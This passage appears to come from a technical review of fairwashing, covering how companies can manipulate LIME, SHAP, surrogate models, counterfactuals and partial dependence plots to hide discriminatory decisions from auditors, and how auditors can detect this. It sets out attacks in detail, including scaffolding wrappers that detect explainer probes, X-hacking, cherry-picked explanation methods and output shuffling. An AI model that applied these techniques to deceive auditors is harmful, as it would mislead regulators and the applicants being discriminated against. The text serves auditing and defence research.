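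Under the formula for the surrogate's gap, a surrogate could also evade the detector by being equally inaccurate for both groups. Suppose a stricter lender approves 150 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, again a gap of 0.20. A surrogate that approves half of the approved applicants in each group and nobody else has T = 0.5 and F = 0 for both groups. It approves 75 men and 25 women, so its gap is 0.10. It is wrong about 100 people in 1,000, and its KL divergence is zero. A short rule list could come close to this just by being too strict. An auditor can catch it by checking the ratio of the two approval rates, which is one third for both the model and the surrogate. This method also lowers fidelity more when approvals are common. For the original lender, who approves half of all applicants, halving the gap this way would reduce fidelity to 75%.

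### Honest surrogates that fit some groups worse

FRAUD-Detect relies on honest surrogates having similar error rates across groups, and often they don't. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the fidelity of honest explanations on four datasets: Adult, law students taking the bar exam, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They tested LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate. The table shows their results for neural networks explained by LIME and by small decision trees, in percentage points:

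| Dataset and groups | LIME, fidelity gap | LIME, signed-error gap | Tree, fidelity gap | Tree, signed-error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Law students, by race | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Defendants, by race | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between groups, averaged over pairs when there are more than two groups. LIME's fidelity was 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group of law students than overall. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited its features, as people often do to keep explanations readable.

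In the signed-error columns, an error is +1 if the surrogate approves someone the model rejected and −1 if it rejects someone the model approved. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between two groups' average signed errors equals the difference between the surrogate's parity gap and the model's. In the lender's fairwashed surrogate, the average is −0.10 for men and +0.10 for women, a difference of 0.20, which is the model's whole parity gap.

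Fidelity gaps are therefore weak evidence of a hidden parity gap. On Adult, LIME was far less faithful for one sex than for the other, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, leaving a signed-error gap of less than one point. The lender's fairwashed surrogate hides the entire parity gap even though it has no fidelity gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues did not run FRAUD-Detect, and their figures don't translate directly into a rate of false alarms. The strict lender's surrogate, for example, is 85% faithful for men and 95% faithful for women, yet its KL divergence is zero. Still, the large gaps they found between groups make it risky to assume that an honest surrogate will score near zero. The gaps were largest for the least fair black boxes. When they retrained the law-student model to be fairer, the decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. Honest companies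 may therefore be most likely to look suspicious when their models are unfair, which is also when an auditor would most expect a cover-up.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used LIME on simulated data and the Adult dataset to look for causes of differences in explanation quality between groups. In one simulation, they deleted the disadvantaged group's training records in which a feature fell below a cutoff, so the model had no training data for part of that group. The more they deleted, the more explanation quality differed between the groups. It also differed more when a feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked a feature that affected the outcome. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. All of these problems can arise without intent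 to deceive.

An auditor could reduce the risk of a false accusation by training many honest surrogates of the same type on the same decisions. If few of them score as high as the company's surrogate, or understate the gap by as much, it becomes less plausible that the company's result is an accident. As a related safeguard, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) counts a difference in explanation quality between groups only if it is statistically significant.

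Asking the company how it made the surrogate may not expose fairwashing. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters, which the training data and code would reveal, from training many models and choosing a convenient one. In the second case, an auditor who reruns the code gets the same model and sees nothing wrong, unless the company discloses the whole search. A company could choose among surrogates in the same way.

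### What "impossible" means

Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that if a black box lacks demographic parity, "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible". In their theorem, fairwashing means that the surrogate understates the black box's gap, whether or not anyone intended it. The proof uses the formula above, in which an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates always understates the gap. The theorem's second half is that measuring T and F in both groups is still enough to build a detector.

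The first half is also too strong, because a surrogate with unequal error rates can still show the right gap. Suppose the lender's surrogate wrongly rejects 25 people and wrongly approves 25 in each group. It still approves 300 men and 200 women, so its gap is 0.20, and its fidelity is 90%. But T is 0.92 for men and 0.88 for women, F is 0.13 for men and 0.08 for women, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. An auditor using 0.01, the strictest threshold in the experiments, would flag this surrogate and pass the one that understates the gap by 0.04.

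A second theorem in the same paper shows that if the black box has a gap, a surrogate can have no gap and equal error rates in both groups only if T = F. Such a surrogate would approve people equally often whether or not the model approved them, so it would be useless as an explanation. A useful surrogate that hides the whole gap must therefore have different error rates in the two groups, but one that hides only part of the gap can have equal error rates, as the strict lender's surrogate does.

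Popoola and Sheppard list this work under "detection impossibility" in their 2026 survey, which overlooks the second half of the first theorem. Several of the survey's other descriptions are also stronger than the original papers, or simply different:

- At one point it credits Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, with proving that no post hoc method satisfying certain axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. A later passage in the survey corrects this. Anders and colleagues proved that any classifier has a counterpart with the same predictions on real data and almost any gradient explanation its maker wants, provided real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. They also proposed a more robust kind of explanation. The result doesn't cover surrogates fitted to decisions about real applicants, since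 those decisions are the same for both models.
- It reports a proof that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no fast method is expected to work in every case. The paper it cites is called *Deceptive alignment monitoring*, a title that suggests a different subject. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) does contain a hardness result of this kind, but for checking one model's fairness across a very large collection of subgroups. Even there, the difficulty concerns the worst case, and practical shortcuts often work. FRAUD-Detect compares two groups and only has to count.
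- It describes *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) as an attack on the way LIME chooses neighbouring cases. The experiments in that paper manipulate the data sample that a company gives to its supervisor.

Other recent work on detection, including *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), deals with companies that alter their model's answers.

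FRAUD-Detect can't catch a surrogate that matches the model's decisions but misrepresents the reasons for them. The "reject this postcode" rule in Lakkaraju and Bastani's argument matches the model every time, so T is 1 and F is 0 in both groups and the KL divergence is zero. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, describe a similar problem with decision trees. They found that even when a model rejects every member of some group, the company can push the question about group membership as far down the surrogate tree as it likes. They had expected that question to be among the first few. Such a tree can be faithful to the model, but an auditor who reads only the top levels will miss the discrimination.

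## Choosing the explanation method that looks best

Building a fairwashed surrogate takes some work. It is easier for a company to run several standard explanation methods on the real model and send the auditor the result that looks best. This changes neither the model nor the methods, so an auditor who reruns the chosen method gets the same output.

The trick works only if the methods give different answers, and they can differ even on a very simple model. Take the lender's linear model and the rejected woman from the earlier SHAP example, who earns 30,000 and has missed three payments. If the lender codes women as 0 and men as 1, three methods give these attributions:

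| Method | Income | Missed payments | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0 |
| SHAP | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The gradient row lists the model's weights, with income counted in thousands. Gradient × input multiplies each weight by the applicant's own value, which is equivalent to comparing her with someone whose entries are all zero. SHAP compares her with the average applicant. All three rows are correct, but sex is first in one, last in another and tied in the third. Because women are coded as 0, gradient × input gives sex a zero for every woman, however strongly the model favours men, so a lender that wanted to hide discrimination would send the second row.

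*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) traces this kind of problem to the design of explanation software, which makes users choose a technique. Different techniques may answer different questions, so users may choose one that doesn't answer theirs. In an audit, the company may choose the technique.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought that raw attributions from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these habits into six measures:

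- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations, and sign agreement only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

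For the rejected woman, the gradient ranks the features in the order sex, missed payments, income, and gradient × input ranks them in the reverse order. Missed payments is the only feature in the top two of both methods, and it is second and negative in both, so the first four measures all equal 0.5. Because the full orders are reversed, the rank correlation is −1 and the pairwise rank agreement is 0.

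Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on COMPAS, the German credit dataset, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features compared with 7 in COMPAS, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions. On the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

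Feature agreement looked better on COMPAS, but the researchers compared the top five features out of only seven, so any two lists had to share at least three. Lists drawn at random would have an average agreement of 0.71.

A company that tries several methods therefore has a good chance of finding a flattering one. Suppose that each of five methods has a 30% chance of leaving sex out of its top three features. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

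1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

The results of real methods are correlated, because the methods all describe the same model and some calculate nearly the same thing. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points, and that gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. If the company's five methods were those two pairs and SHAP, and each pair behaved as one method, the chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If all five always agreed, it would be 30%. The company can raise its chances again by trying other settings and random seeds.

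An expert who sees conflicting explanations might not know which to believe. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of strongly conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants picked SHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and others said that LIME and SHAP suited data in tables. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky in an audit for discrimination, because the surprising explanation may be the important one. One participant noticed that gradient × input showed only age and race as important, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data.

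The paper also reports that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve disagreements in their own work, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven relied on personal preferences, five had no clear approach, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

### Who can choose, and what they gain

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list four stages at which someone could manipulate an explanation: the training data, the model, the choice of cases to explain, and the generation of the explanation. They focus on the last because it requires the least power. A contractor who only supplies explanations and can't change the model can still switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it produces a convenient explanation. Changing the settings might attract less attention than switching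 methods from one applicant to the next, because the explanations keep the same format.

Their main example uses counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to an application that would have reversed the decision. They applied a range of counterfactual algorithms to one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset and printed eight different results. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. None of the other seven changed sex, so a lender that wanted to keep it out of the explanation could have used any of them. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) studied 40 datasets and found that someone could often include or exclude a chosen feature just by switching explanations. A popular program called DiCE makes this even easier by letting its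 user list the features that an explanation may change. If the list omits sex, no explanation will mention it.

Goethals and colleagues expect companies to use this freedom to avoid liability, promote their beliefs or make money. For instance, a lender might suggest the change that would lead to its most profitable interest rate. It could also tell applicants it favors to borrow slightly less, and tell others to double their income. The explanations would then be discriminatory even if the model wasn't, and an auditor who tested only the model would miss this. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls the power that such explanations give decision makers "unchecked". Having many explanations to choose from does less harm when both sides want the same thing, as when a bank's own data scientists are fixing a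 model. Goethals and colleagues take this contrast between cooperative and adversarial settings from the computer scientist Sebastian Bordt and colleagues.

Calling a choice of explanation dishonest requires some standard for the right one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the criterion the company really uses. A company can escape a check based on this definition by announcing its criterion after it has seen the options. In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. It would have accepted a man of the same age with a temporary job and an income of 28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of 26,000. Two standard criteria rank these explanations differently.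 The first ranks higher if the bank prefers fewer changes, because it changes two features and the second changes three. The second ranks higher if the bank prefers a smaller distance from the original application, measured on a common scale, because its distance is 1.025 and the first's is 1.044.

The paper also describes an experiment on the Adult dataset in which the company claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes from ten runs of DiCE, but secretly rejected any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the code and the seeds would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In the first 100, eight explanations were worse than another that the company could have given. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of missing the manipulation, while one who checks 50 has less than a 2% chance.

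Larger samples help only when the auditor can regenerate the alternatives. When the researchers compared average scores instead, the restricted explanations changed fewer features than the unrestricted ones in 25 of 100 comparisons. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so banning some features can lead it to a simpler one. An auditor who saw only the scores might therefore prefer the manipulated explanations.

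### Searching for a model with the right explanation

A company can also keep the explanation method fixed and try different models. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) names this practice after p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one with a significant result. X-hacking works because some models in the Rashomon set give a chosen feature a much lower attribution than others do.

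The researchers trained an ordinary random forest on each of 23 standard datasets. They wanted to push the forest's most important feature, according to SHAP, out of the top three without losing accuracy. First they ran an automated model search for an hour, with no instructions about explanations. For about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models had the explanation they wanted. For another third, nearly all of them did, so a company could have got its explanation without cheating.

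Next they built a program that searched for models with both high accuracy and a low attribution. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, and for 14 of those it took less than six minutes. It needed a little over two minutes on a credit approval dataset and 55 minutes on the German credit data. A longer test covered the four most important features of each dataset, 92 in all. For 20 of these features, neither this program nor a random search found a suitable model within 12 hours. For most of the rest, the program was about three times as fast as the random search.

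Whether a feature's SHAP values can be manipulated without losing accuracy depends on how much of its information other features also carry. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse the sign of these values without losing accuracy if other features contained the same information, but not if the feature was the only source. They conclude that X-hacking would always reduce accuracy if all the features were independent. Unfortunately for auditors, sensitive attributes often have proxies, as sex does in the Adult dataset.

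The attack is probably somewhat less effective than these results suggest. A default random forest is easy to beat, and an auditor could demand accuracy close to the best available. The SHAP values also came from samples of only 100 cases. A program that picks the lowest of many rough estimates will tend to pick some that are low by chance, and these would rise when an auditor recalculated them on more data. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

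If the company deploys the model it found, the low attribution to sex is accurate, but women may fare no better because the model can use proxies for sex instead. To check whether the company searched for a favorable explanation, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor train many reasonable models on the same data and plot their attributions to the feature. If the company's figure is far from the others, it is suspect. The auditor needs the training data for this test and has to guess which models an honest developer might have tried.

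### Asking for several explanations

When a company shows only one explanation, an auditor can demand more. Seeing the gradient and SHAP next to gradient × input would at least show the auditor that the zero for sex depends on the method. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations and argues for treating disagreement between them as a source of insight into the model. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data in which the methods agree, where a company gains less by choosing between them. It attributes disagreements to how methods handle features that depend on one another and features whose effects combine.

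Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explainers agree about it more, with the developer setting the amount of disagreement. The aim is to spare users confusion, but a company could use the same training to make a misleading explanation look well supported. An auditor also can't rely on a majority vote among the methods, since several of them may work in nearly the same way.

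Averaging has the same weakness. To average the rejected woman's three explanations, the auditor could first convert each into shares that add up to 100%, ignoring the signs. Sex then gets 77% from the gradient, nothing from gradient × input and 33% from SHAP. Its average is 37%, the highest of the three features. If the company adds integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, which for a linear model gives exactly the same attributions as gradient × input, the average for sex falls to 28% and sex drops to last place, even though the company hasn't altered any of the individual explanations.

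Averaging several explanation methods offers some protection against a different attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to change its explanation. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) tested this on 100 samples. On a correlation measure of the attack's success, the average scored 0.54, while the individual methods scored between 0.74 and 0.82, so averaging weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Adding more methods may not remove the remaining effect, because in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), the gains in robustness levelled off as the number of methods grew.

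### Fixing the method in advance

If the auditor chooses the method, the company can't pick the one that makes it look best. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation and, until then, to make companies disclose their methods and settings. The cherry-picking paper adds that the rules should cover random seeds and computing budgets. With disclosure alone, a company could still try 50 seeds and disclose only one. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the seeds or asking for results across a list of them.

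According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, without omitting any. The official commentary doesn't require a particular method for selecting those reasons. For the rejected woman, sex is a principal reason under the gradient method but not a reason at all under gradient × input.

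Regulators who want to specify an explanation method will find little agreement about which is best. Researchers have proposed many measures of how faithfully an explanation describes a model, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that users are still unclear about how to proceed. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that a new measure, AXE, detected fairwashed explanations that earlier measures missed. But a company allowed to choose the measure can pick one that favors the explanation it prefers. For an audit of discrimination, it is probably better to choose the method based on the question the auditor wants to answer. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model treats women differently needs a method that compares them with men, rather than one like gradient × input, which compares them with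 a row of zeros.

A company that knows which explanation method will be used can also design its model around that method. The X-hacking program succeeded because its target, a lower SHAP value, was known in advance. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) considers an attacker who knows the exact mixture of methods in an average, and treats this as harder to defend against than a case where the defender can draw from a pool of methods. An auditor could apply this by publishing a list of acceptable methods and drawing one at random after the company has fixed its model. The paper hypothesizes that an attack designed for one method will transfer poorly to others. That is less likely to hold for X-hacking, which changes how much the model actually relies on a feature. Drawing between LIME and SHAP would also add little protection, because both query the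 model with made-up applications, which a company can prepare for whichever method is drawn.

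## Models that behave fairly only on an explainer's test inputs

LIME and SHAP both query a model with altered copies of a person's record. A company that can recognise these copies can treat them differently from real applications. Slack and colleagues used this technique, called scaffolding, to disguise models that decided by race or gender alone.

### How the wrapper works

The company starts with its biased model f and adds a harmless model ψ, which ignores the sensitive attribute. A third model, the detector, guesses whether each incoming record is real. The wrapped model is

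e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record
e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks like a probe

Suppose the lender rejects every woman and approves every man. If the detector flags a record as a probe, the wrapped model instead approves anyone who applied on an even-numbered date. The lender still rejects real women, but LIME mostly measures the date rule, so its explanation ranks the date as the most important factor.

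To train the detector, the company needs a sample of real records and the explainer's method for altering them. It makes altered copies and labels the originals "real" and the copies "probe", except that a copy that matches a real record is also labeled "real". It then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest with 100 trees. The training doesn't use the biased model, so the same detector could protect any model that handles the same kind of record.

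LIME's probes are easy to spot because LIME adds random noise to every feature. When Slack and colleagues projected the COMPAS records and their LIME copies onto two dimensions, the two sets still looked very different. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, suggest that impossible values are part of the reason. If every real age is a whole number, for example, a defendant aged 31.4 must be a probe. SHAP fills in values from its background data, so the detector usually has to rely on unusual combinations of values.

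For one COMPAS defendant, LIME assigned coefficients of −0.42 to race and 0.0 to an irrelevant feature in the original biased model. After the attack, the coefficients were 0.0 for race and 0.42 for the irrelevant feature.

### The experiments

Slack and colleagues tested scaffolding on COMPAS, the German credit data, and Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 American communities. Each biased rule used only the sensitive attribute. The COMPAS rule, for example, labelled every African-American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk.

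The harmless rule relied on a decoy feature. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the researchers added a made-up feature unrelated to race. For German Credit, they used a real one, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They also tried a harmless rule that depended on whether two made-up decoys matched.

The researchers built the wrappers on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The first three columns show how often the attack moved the top attribution away from the sensitive attribute. The last column shows how often a wrapped model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased rule on real cases.

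| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with biased rule (SHAP wrapper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

Wrappers built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased rule on every real case. When two decoy features were used, LIME ranked them first and second for nearly everyone, and race came third about as often as any other feature. The German test set had only 100 applicants, so its percentages are rough.

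### Why SHAP is harder to fool

SHAP's attributions, unlike LIME's, must add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. The actual output comes from the biased model, so that model has some influence on the attributions, but SHAP may attribute the output to the wrong features.

Suppose the lender's applications have ten features, including sex and date, and the detector never makes a mistake. The average output over the background data is 0.5. For a woman who applied on an odd date, both rules output 0, a rejection. Revealing her date moves the output from 0.5 to 0 and no other feature moves it, so the date gets an attribution of −0.5 and sex gets zero.

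The lender has more trouble hiding the bias when a woman applied on an even date. The harmless rule approves every probe that contains her date, but the biased rule rejects her real application. The output therefore falls to 0 only when SHAP completes her record by revealing the last feature. Each feature comes last in a tenth of the possible orders. Averaged over all the orders, the date gets +0.40 and each of the other nine features gets −0.10, which adds up to the required −0.50. SHAP therefore gives sex the same negative contribution as income or missed payments.

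So with a perfect detector, the sum rule wouldn't expose the lender. But real detectors miss some of SHAP's probes. If SHAP changes only the woman's sex, the result may look exactly like a real man's application, in which case the wrapped model will approve it under the biased rule and sex will get a larger attribution.

With a second decoy, such leaks are more likely to make race the top-ranked feature. Suppose two decoys decide the outcome together, and each is as likely to be 0 as 1. Revealing the first doesn't change the expected prediction, and revealing the second determines the outcome. Each decoy comes second in half the orders, so each gets an attribution of 0.25 in size, compared with 0.50 for a single decoy. Race then ranks first if its attribution is larger than 0.25. Slack and colleagues similarly explain the weaker results with two decoys by saying that the sum rule tends to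 spread attributions over several features when no single one is most informative.

### What the attack costs the company

The detector can also mistake real people for probes. Those people get the harmless rule, which is why the SHAP wrappers didn't always agree with the biased rule. When the harmless rule uses a made-up decoy, it agrees with the biased rule about half the time by chance, so the share of real cases flagged must be roughly twice the share of disagreements. By that estimate, the detector flagged about 18% of the COMPAS defendants and about half the communities. A company using such a wrapper to discriminate would therefore do it much less consistently than it intended.

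The accuracy the detector needs depends on the explainer. Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and scored them by F1, which combines the share of probes a detector catches with the share of flagged inputs that really are probes. LIME was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but the effect grew only gradually, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

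The company also benefits from knowing which explainer the auditor will use. Wrappers built against LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing an explainer's settings protected the auditor much less than switching explainers. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood sizes and with a different measure of distance. The attack on SHAP still worked when the number of background records changed from 10 to 5 or 15, and a background of all zeros made it stronger.

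The biased rules were artificially simple. Any auditor who counted decisions by race would notice a model that labels every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, and scaffolding does not hide those counts. A real company would probably have a smaller bias inside a more complicated model. It would also need a believable decoy, since an auditor would ask why application dates decide who gets a loan. A fairer version of the company's own model would make a better ψ than a single irrelevant feature. Its decisions would usually match the biased model's, so mistaking a real applicant for a test input would matter less.

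### Later tests

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) reran the attack on the same three datasets. Their LIME wrappers matched the biased rule on at least 99% of cases. Their SHAP wrappers matched it on 91% to 93% of cases for COMPAS and 83% for German Credit, close to the original results. On Communities and Crime, the SHAP wrappers matched it on 97% to 99% of cases, far above the original 75%, so that low original result may not be typical.

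They also measured the detectors directly, averaging the accuracy on real records and on probes. The scores were 0.99 for LIME but only 0.71 to 0.85 for SHAP. On Communities and Crime, the high agreement means that the SHAP detector rarely mistook a real community for a probe, so most of its errors must have been missed probes. Missing probes should make the bias harder to hide. On that dataset, their score for how highly SHAP ranked the features the model used barely fell, from 0.08 to 0.07, but it was low even without an attack.

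In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reran the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. The attack's success against LIME rose sharply above an F1 score of about 0.75, while its success against SHAP rose gradually from about 0.5. They used mostly the original code, so this is better evidence that the code works than that the attack would succeed elsewhere.

An auditor might try to score an explanation's quality, but some scores have the same weakness as the explainers. One common score checks whether altering the features marked as important in an explanation changes the output a lot. Another checks whether altering the unimportant features changes it only a little. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* tested both on ten combinations of wrapped model and decoy. The first failed to rank the true explanation above the decoy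 in three cases, and the second failed in seven.

The paper's own score, AXE, uses only real records. It takes the feature an explanation ranks first, finds the people whose values for that feature are closest to those of the person in question, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. In one COMPAS test, race scored 0.99 and the decoy 0.74, and the true explanation scored higher in all ten comparisons. The conditions were favourable because race alone determined the decisions. If a permitted feature predicted the decisions as well as race did, it could score just as highly.

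None of these follow-ups used a more realistic bias. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which uses scaffolding to test a new explainer, also keeps the original datasets and one-feature rules.

### Exact zeros and reordered scores

Scaffolding leaves traces in SHAP partly because the decoy rule isn't designed to cancel out the biased decisions. A company could instead choose the model's outputs on unrealistic records so that they cancel the biased decisions exactly. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example where this works perfectly. The real values of two features form a ring when plotted against each other. The researchers chose the model's outputs in the empty regions so that the first feature's SHAP value was zero everywhere on the ring, even though the output there clearly depended on that feature.

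They also prove that this trick has a limit. Suppose an auditor calculates SHAP values for every possible combination of the features' real values, including combinations that no real person has. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for all of them, the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in that range, though it may still use proxies for it.

Scaffolding also requires data to train the detector, and someone who only distributes another company's model may not have that data. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) proposes an attack that needs only the sensitive attribute and the model's scores. For example, a model that ignores sex might give two women scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two men 0.8 and 0.6. The attacker reassigns the same four scores so that the men get 0.9 and 0.8 and the women get 0.7 and 0.6. The average score is still 0.75. Yuan and Dasgupta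 calculate exact Shapley values from such averages and prove that these values give sex an attribution of zero.

Practical versions of SHAP are harder to fool. Yuan and Dasgupta show that for a linear model with independent features, the attribution to sex equals the change in each person's score, so the attack is plainly visible. The attack also needs a group of people to reorder, so a lender that scores applicants one at a time cannot use it. *The Unseen Hand*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that the 2024 attack sometimes failed to change fairness at all, and explores ways to control the amount of manipulation.

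### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To plot a car insurer's predictions against age, an analyst sets every customer's age to 20 and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. For feature j at value v, the height of the plot is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other features of person i)

where the sum runs over all n people. A driver who has held a licence for forty years becomes a 20-year-old with forty years' experience. No such customer exists, so the insurer can choose the model's output for that record without changing anyone's premium.

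Xin and colleagues adapt scaffolding to exploit this. Their detector learns to separate real records from random combinations of values that occur in the data, so it can't rely on fractional ages. When it flags a record as unrealistic, the wrapped model gives an output that pulls the average to the height the company wants:

output = [target − (1 − λ) × ρ] / λ

Here λ is the share of altered records that the detector flags, and ρ is the original model's average prediction for the rest. Suppose the insurer wants the plot to show 0.10 claims a year at every age. At age 20, the detector flags 70% of the altered records, and the original model predicts an average of 0.25 claims for the rest. The wrapped model must then predict (0.10 − 0.3 × 0.25) / 0.7, or about 0.036, for the flagged records. The plot then shows 0.10 at age 20, although the wrapped model still predicts 0.25 for real 20-year-olds.

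If the detector flagged only half the records, the formula would give −0.05, which is impossible for a number of claims. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the required output can fall outside the possible range. The attack therefore works best when the feature is closely related to others, because changing it then produces many unrealistic records.

They tested it on nearly 100,000 French motor insurance policies, where the driver's age and the age of the driving licence had a correlation of 0.92. A single wrapped model flattened the plots for both driver's age and vehicle value. On COMPAS, the original plots showed lower predicted reoffending for older defendants and for Asian and Native American defendants. The attack flattened these plots too, although age was much less correlated with the other features.

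Flagging more records generally brings the plot closer to what the company wants to show, but it also changes more predictions about real people. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, the wrapped model kept 92% of the original predictions on average. It flattened the plot of a feature that mattered and produced a rising line for one that had no effect.

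American insurance regulators use these plots. In its guidance, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects insurers that set rates with tree-based models to submit plots relating each predictor to the outcome. Xin and colleagues advise against treating a flat plot as proof that a model doesn't discriminate. Even without manipulation, a plot can be flat when a feature raises predictions for some people and lowers them for others.

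An auditor can get more information by plotting a separate curve for each person instead of only the average. On COMPAS, the full set of curves revealed anomalies after the attack because the outputs for unrealistic records were so extreme. The 10th and 90th percentile curves revealed much less, so an insurer that sent only a summary could still hide the manipulation. Xin and colleagues add that a more careful attacker might also make the individual curves look less suspicious.

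## Defences for explainers that perturb inputs

Scaffolding works only if the wrapper can distinguish an explainer's probes from real applications. An auditor can make the probes more realistic, or look for signs of a wrapper by comparing how the model treats probes and real records. Researchers have tried both, mostly on the three datasets and one-feature rules that Slack and colleagues used.

### More realistic probes

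Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replace LIME's random noise with records from a generative adversarial network. This consists of two neural networks trained against each other: a generator that makes up records and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The defence has four steps:

1. The auditor trains both networks on real records.
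2. To explain a decision about one person, the auditor feeds her categorical values into the generator, which steers it towards people like her.
3. The discriminator scores the made-up records, and the auditor throws out the least realistic.
4. The auditor submits the rest to the company's model and fits LIME's linear model to the answers.

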